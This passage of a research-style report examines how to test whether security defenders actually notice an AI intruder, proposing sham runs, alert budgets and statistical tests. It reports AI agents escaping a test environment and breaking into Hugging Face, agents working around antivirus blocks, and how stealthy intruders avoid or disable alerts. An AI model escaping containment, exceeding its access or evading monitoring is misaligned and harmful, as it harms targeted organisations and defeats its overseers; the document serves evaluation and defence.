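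| MITRE, 2024 | Commercial EDR products | Harmless actions during the attack | MITRE's staff, who knew the attack | Yes |

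## How can one tell whether an AI intruder was noticed?

Harmless activity on a busy network sets off alerts during almost any attack, so an alert alone does not show that anyone noticed the intruder. A better test is to show analysts runs with an intruder and similar runs without one, ask whether they saw an intrusion without telling them which runs had one, and compare their answers for the two groups. The definition of "noticed" and the test design below are proposals, not an established standard, though several parts have published precedents.

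### Five events that "detected" can mean

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company and copies its payroll files to an outside server. "The company detected it" could refer to any of five events:

| Event | Example | What it shows if nothing else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Activity recorded | The EDR product stores a record of the upload | An investigator could reconstruct the theft later |
| Alert raised | The product reports the upload as suspicious | The product's rules cover this behaviour |
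| Alert read | An analyst opens the alert | The alert got through the queue |
| Activity judged an intrusion | The analyst concludes that an intruder is copying files | The defenders understood what was happening |
| Action taken in time | Someone cuts the connection before the upload finishes | The defence worked |

"Noticed" should mean that a defender judged the activity to be an intrusion while there was still time to stop it. An alert alone is not enough, since Target received alerts about its intruders in 2013 and still did not notice them in this sense. Requiring a successful response would be too strict, because an analyst at an outside contractor may recognise an intrusion immediately but have no authority to disconnect the customer's machines. In that case, the intruder was noticed but the response failed.

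The five events don't always happen in this order. A product can block an upload before anyone has judged it. The maintainer who refused the malicious code from AISI's agent did so without an alert from any security product. An AI defender can also make the judgement, provided the organisation would act on its verdict as it would on an analyst's. A verdict that has to wait for a person to read it counts only as an alert.

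Some published measures merge these events. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), one AI model imitates five known threat groups against an AI defender. The paper measures time to detection from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. An ordinary log entry may come within seconds, so the time to detection can be very short even if the defender never realises it is under attack. Reporting separate times for the log entry, the alert and the response would avoid this.

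ALERT-BENCH, the test that Tsegai and colleagues used to study language models as analysts, isolates the analyst's judgement by testing whether the model correctly dismisses or escalates each alert. But every case starts with an alert that someone has already opened, so the test can't measure how often an intruder would trigger an alert that someone opens.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company later reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

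Several security tools also produced alerts, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's fuller report. The alerts did not rise in severity as they should have, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face credits a system that uses language models to sort security signals, and says that correlating those signals flagged the compromise. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late.

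Whether the discovery came in time depends on what the intruder wanted. The agents had already reached some internal datasets and several credentials, so if those were the goal, the company noticed too late. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, so if the goal had been to plant malicious code in them, the same discovery might have come soon enough. A tester therefore has to define the intruder's goal before the run.

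Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack of Hugging Face* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. An alert raised on Saturday morning but not read until Monday is no use against an attack that fast. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had warnings too. According to Metz and Stone, one of its teams saw in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. This did not lead to a response that prevented the July intrusion. The company later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

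### The coincidence problem

Suppose that harmless activity on a network sets off two alerts an hour on average. A three-hour run will then contain six such alerts on average. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−2 × 3) = 1 − e^(−6) ≈ 99.75%

A tester who counted any alert during the run as a detection would report one almost every time, even with no intruder on the network. False alerts often come in bursts, which lowers the chance that a run contains any. If they came in groups of ten, with the same average of two alerts an hour, that chance would be 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. This is still far too high for an alert alone to be good evidence that an intruder was noticed.

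To keep the chance of a coincidental alert during a three-hour run to 5%, a product could raise only about one false alert every 60 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete AISI's Zero Energy range. For an attack of that length, the limit would be about one false alert every 300 hours (12.5 days).

An alert shows that the intruder was noticed only if the tester can trace it to something the intruder did. Matching alerts to actions by time is unreliable. In the experiment by Prinos and Brush, the automated attacker NodeZero averaged about 120 actions per attack, and an attack took roughly one to two hours. With an action every 30 to 60 seconds on average, almost any alert would fall within a minute of one by chance. A narrow time window can also miss real detections. For the two Defender rules that Prinos and Brush examined most closely, Defender logged no block within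 a minute of a matching attack action, and the median delays ranged from eight to 24 minutes.

Tracing an alert through the program, account and machine involved is better than just counting alerts. One of the two rules looks for commands that an intruder runs on other machines, and it fired 47 times. Nineteen of those alerts were for processes that NodeZero's commands had started, and the rest involved command shells and NodeZero's own implants. Counting alone would not have distinguished this rule from the password-theft rule, which had fired mostly on Windows' own services. Prinos and Brush recommend checking a product's records against an independent log from the attacker's side.

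Tracing alerts to the attacker's log can establish that the product reported the intruder, but a working analyst doesn't have that log. To the analyst, the one alert about the intruder may look just like the six false ones around it.

### A test with sham runs

A sham run has normal activity but no intruder. Like a placebo in a drug trial, it provides a baseline by showing how often analysts report an intrusion when there is none. If they report an intrusion in 80% of intruder runs and 75% of sham runs, they have hardly noticed the intruder.

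A test could work as follows:

1. The testers build a network and fill it with realistic administrative work, such as backups, updates, remote logins and password resets. They draw the tasks for every run at random from the same pool.
2. They run the security product for a few weeks without an intruder, so that it can learn what is normal and they can count its false alerts.
3. They fix the product's settings, the intruder's goal, the length of a run and the alert budget, which is the number of false alerts a day that the analysts will accept.
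4. They choose at random which runs will contain an intruder.
5. Analysts work a normal shift during each run. If they conclude that an intrusion is under way, they write down when they reached that conclusion and which activity they mean.
6. The testers compare these notes with the attacker's log, then reset the machines and clear the old alerts before the next run.

Fixing the settings beforehand stops testers from choosing a threshold that suits the results. The RapSheet researchers could have done this, because they set their threshold after learning which groups of alerts were real. To choose the alert budget, a company could use a measure described in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that combines the cost of operating a detection system with the damage from missed intrusions.

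An analyst's report counts as noticing the intruder only if it concerns something the intruder did. An analyst who accuses an administrator of theft while the intruder is active on another machine has raised a false alarm, even though the run contained an intruder.

Some of the administrative tasks should differ from an attack only in being authorised, like the changes to login settings that led MITRE to discard Test 2. The analysts should be able to ask a colleague whether a change was approved, as they could at a real company.

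The analysts must not know whether they are watching an intruder run or a sham run. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI defenders, which cannot see the established facts of the attack while they work. If every intruder run begins with a new account and a connection from the testers' computer, human analysts will soon learn to look for those. A sham run should therefore begin with the same kind of account and connection, used for harmless work.

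Even so, the analysts know they are in a test. If half the runs contain an intruder, they will be more suspicious than staff at a company that suffers one intrusion a year. The testers can use more sham runs than intruder runs and keep the proportion secret, but the results will probably still overstate how often ordinary staff would notice an intruder.

### Runs with blocking on and off

An AI agent can change its plan when a product blocks it. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents altered a program that antivirus software had deleted and regained control of the server. A block may therefore make an intruder quieter, or it may cause repeated failed attempts that are easier to spot. If the product blocks the intruder at the first step, an analyst may have little to notice.

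Separate runs with blocking on and off answer different questions:

| | Blocking off | Blocking on |
|---|---|---|
| **Intruder** | Do analysts notice before the intruder reaches its goal? | Does the product stop the intruder, how does the intruder adapt, and do the blocks help analysts notice? |
| **Sham** | How often do analysts report an intrusion that isn't there? | How often do they do so, and how much legitimate work does the product block? |

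With blocking off, the analysts' own responses must not stop the attack either. They could send requests such as "disconnect this server" to a response desk run by the testers, which would record each request without carrying it out. The attack would then continue, and the testers would learn when the intruder reached its goal.

These runs alone would not show how a company's defences behave in practice. Prinos and Brush point out that Defender's automatic response is set to full automation by default. Switching it off would isolate what is being tested, but the results might not apply to companies that leave it on.

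*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides a precedent for comparing two conditions on the same network, but it always ran the condition without an AI defender first. A random order would be safer, because a commercial product's behaviour can change between runs, as Defender's did for Prinos and Brush, and such a change could be mistaken for an effect of the AI defender. Prinos and Brush also suggest varying the account in which the attacker starts.

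The parts of the design differ in how much support they have in published work:

| Part of the design | Published precedent |
|---|---|
| Same network with and without a defender | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* |
| Hiding the facts of the attack from the defender | *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, for AI defenders |
| Judging both real and false alerts | Tsegai and colleagues, for language models |
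| Separate runs with blocking on and off | MITRE's detection and protection tests |
| Comparing detection at a fixed number of false alarms | DARPA's 1998 evaluation |
| Attacker's log and clearing alerts between runs | Prinos and Brush |
| Sham runs with human analysts who don't know whether an AI intruder is present | None among the AI tests compared above |

Combining these parts, and counting only a timely judgement as noticing, is original reasoning that nobody has yet tried out as a whole.

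### What should the results say?

A useful result might read, "At ten false alerts a day, analysts noticed the intruder in 12 of 20 runs and reported an intrusion in 2 of 20 sham runs with no intruder." The result should also state how much activity the network carried, because the daily number of false alerts depends on it. McHugh made this point about DARPA's tests.

The time to notice should run from the intruder's first action to when a defender judged the activity to be an intrusion. Measuring from the alert makes defenders look faster than they were. AISI contained its July incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun up to three days earlier.

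The result should also include runs in which nobody noticed the intruder. Suppose analysts notice it in four of ten runs, after one, two, three and four hours. The average for those four runs is two and a half hours, but the median over all ten is "not noticed by the end of the run", because nobody noticed in the other six.

Finally, the testers need to count response time as well as detection time. An analyst who recognises the intrusion after four hours and takes another 90 minutes to disconnect the server is half an hour too late if the intruder reaches its goal after five hours.

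### How many runs are enough?

Suppose analysts report an intrusion in 8 of 10 intruder runs and 3 of 10 sham runs. That looks like a clear difference, but chance could still explain it. Fisher's exact test starts from the 11 reports in 20 runs and asks how often at least eight of them would fall on the intruder runs if the reports had nothing to do with the intruder. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 11 reports among 20 runs, and 5,860 of them put eight or more on the intruder runs:

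5,860 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.035

This is the one-sided p-value, which considers only differences in the expected direction. The two-sided value, which also counts equally large differences in the other direction, is about 0.07. Only the one-sided result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the testers should choose between the two tests before they see the data. A two-sided test is more cautious, because a distracting attack could in principle make analysts less likely to report an intrusion.

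Ten runs of each kind are too few to reliably detect even an effect this large. If the true rates were 80% and 30%, a test of this size would reach two-sided significance only about 43% of the time. With 20 runs of each kind and the same proportions (16 against 6), the two-sided p-value would be about 0.004.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while AISI later reported three in ten. A difference of one attempt could easily be due to chance.

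A small test can't show that an intruder is reliably stealthy either. If analysts miss it in all ten runs, their true rate of noticing it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. We can learn a lot about one analyst from twenty runs with that person, but much less about analysts in general.

### Alerts and silence from an over-sensitive product

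An alert from a product with perfect detection and a 90% false-positive rate, like those Booth described to CyberScoop, is weak evidence that anyone noticed the intruder. Such a product would raise alerts about almost any intruder, and analysts are unlikely to pick out the right alert from thousands of false ones. The absence of an alert would be far more informative, because an intruder who sets off none on a product that flags most harmless administrative work must look very ordinary.

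A product that rarely raises alerts has the opposite property. Suppose a tester knows that an intruder was present and wants to know whether it was conspicuous or stealthy. The two percentage columns give invented chances that each product raises at least one alert about the intruder's actions during a run:

| | Conspicuous intruder | Stealthy intruder | Likelihood ratio of an alert, for "conspicuous" | Likelihood ratio of silence, for "stealthy" |
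|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-sensitive product | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 40 |
| Strict product | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.9 |

The over-sensitive product misses 40% of stealthy intruders but only 1% of conspicuous ones, so it is 40 times as likely to raise no alert when the intruder is stealthy. The strict product also misses half of the conspicuous intruders, so the absence of an alert from it is only weak evidence that an intruder was stealthy.

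The argument applies to a tester who knows the intruder was there. Defenders don't know this, and when an over-sensitive product raises no alert, they have good reason to think the network is clean. An intruder that avoids triggering an alert therefore also makes defenders less likely to search for it.

A lack of alerts is evidence that the intruder went unnoticed only if the product was working. The intruder may have switched the product off, or the product may have lost its connection. The testers can check this by ending each run with an action that the product always reports.

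AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* illustrates the difficulty of telling whether an intruder was noticed. AISI let AI agents probe a copy of its research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI gives no false-alert rate for either system and mentions no sham run. The basic system may have flagged nothing only because it was insensitive. The advanced system's alerts are more informative if such behaviour is rare on the platform, which seems likely, but a few sham runs would have shown whether it is.

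### Would such a test cost too much?

The AI attacker is a small part of the cost. AISI's whole exercise used less than £1,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, but its most experienced engineers had to spend time separating serious findings from noise.

Analysts would also be the main expense in a test of whether an intruder is noticed. Twenty intruder runs and 20 sham runs, each done once with blocking on and once with it off, make 80 runs. At three hours per run, one analyst would work 240 hours, which costs $12,000 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. At 15.4 hours per run, the total would be 1,232 hours and about $62,000, not counting the network, software licences and staff to run the test. That is too much to spend on a quick check of every new model, but modest for testing a claim that a model can evade a professional security team.

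Testers could save work by storing the records from each run and showing them to several analysts, much as Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded activity to language models. This would also separate differences between analysts from differences between attacks. Recordings would not work for the runs with blocking on, because a recorded intruder can't react to what an analyst does.

### What if the noise is unrealistic?

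Sham runs only partly solve the problem of artificial noise. They show whether analysts can tell the intruder from the harmless activity in the test, but an intruder might be harder to spot on a busier or messier network.

Testers can at least measure the problem by comparing the false alerts in their sham runs, rule by rule, with those on a working company's network. If a rule fires 50 times a day at the company and never in the sham runs, the test is missing whatever triggers it. A company could go further and use its own ordinary working days as the sham runs. But releasing an AI intruder on the same network would be risky, as the escapes in July 2026 showed. A copy of the network with the same detection systems, like AISI's, may be the best compromise, though it would still need realistic users.

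### Should a danger assessment ignore defenders?

A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous might prefer to leave defenders out of its tests. Defences differ from one company to the next, many targets have hardly any, and a model that fails against one product may succeed against another. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the model's "true capabilities". Those safeguards restrain the model rather than protect the target, but the reasoning is similar because both are obstacles to measuring what the model can do.

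Tests without defenders are worth keeping because they show what a model could do to a company that isn't watching for intruders, and because a developer should not call a model safe merely because one security product stopped it. But these tests can't measure a model's ability to stay hidden. If two models have the same completion rate on The Last Ones, one that uses only a few careful logins may be much more dangerous to a company with a competent security operations center than one that scans every machine at once.

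A developer may argue that releasing a model is acceptable because companies would notice an attack. A completion rate on an undefended network can't support that claim, because no defenders were there to notice. A log full of alerts can't support it either, unless the developer also shows how many alerts there would have been without the intruder.
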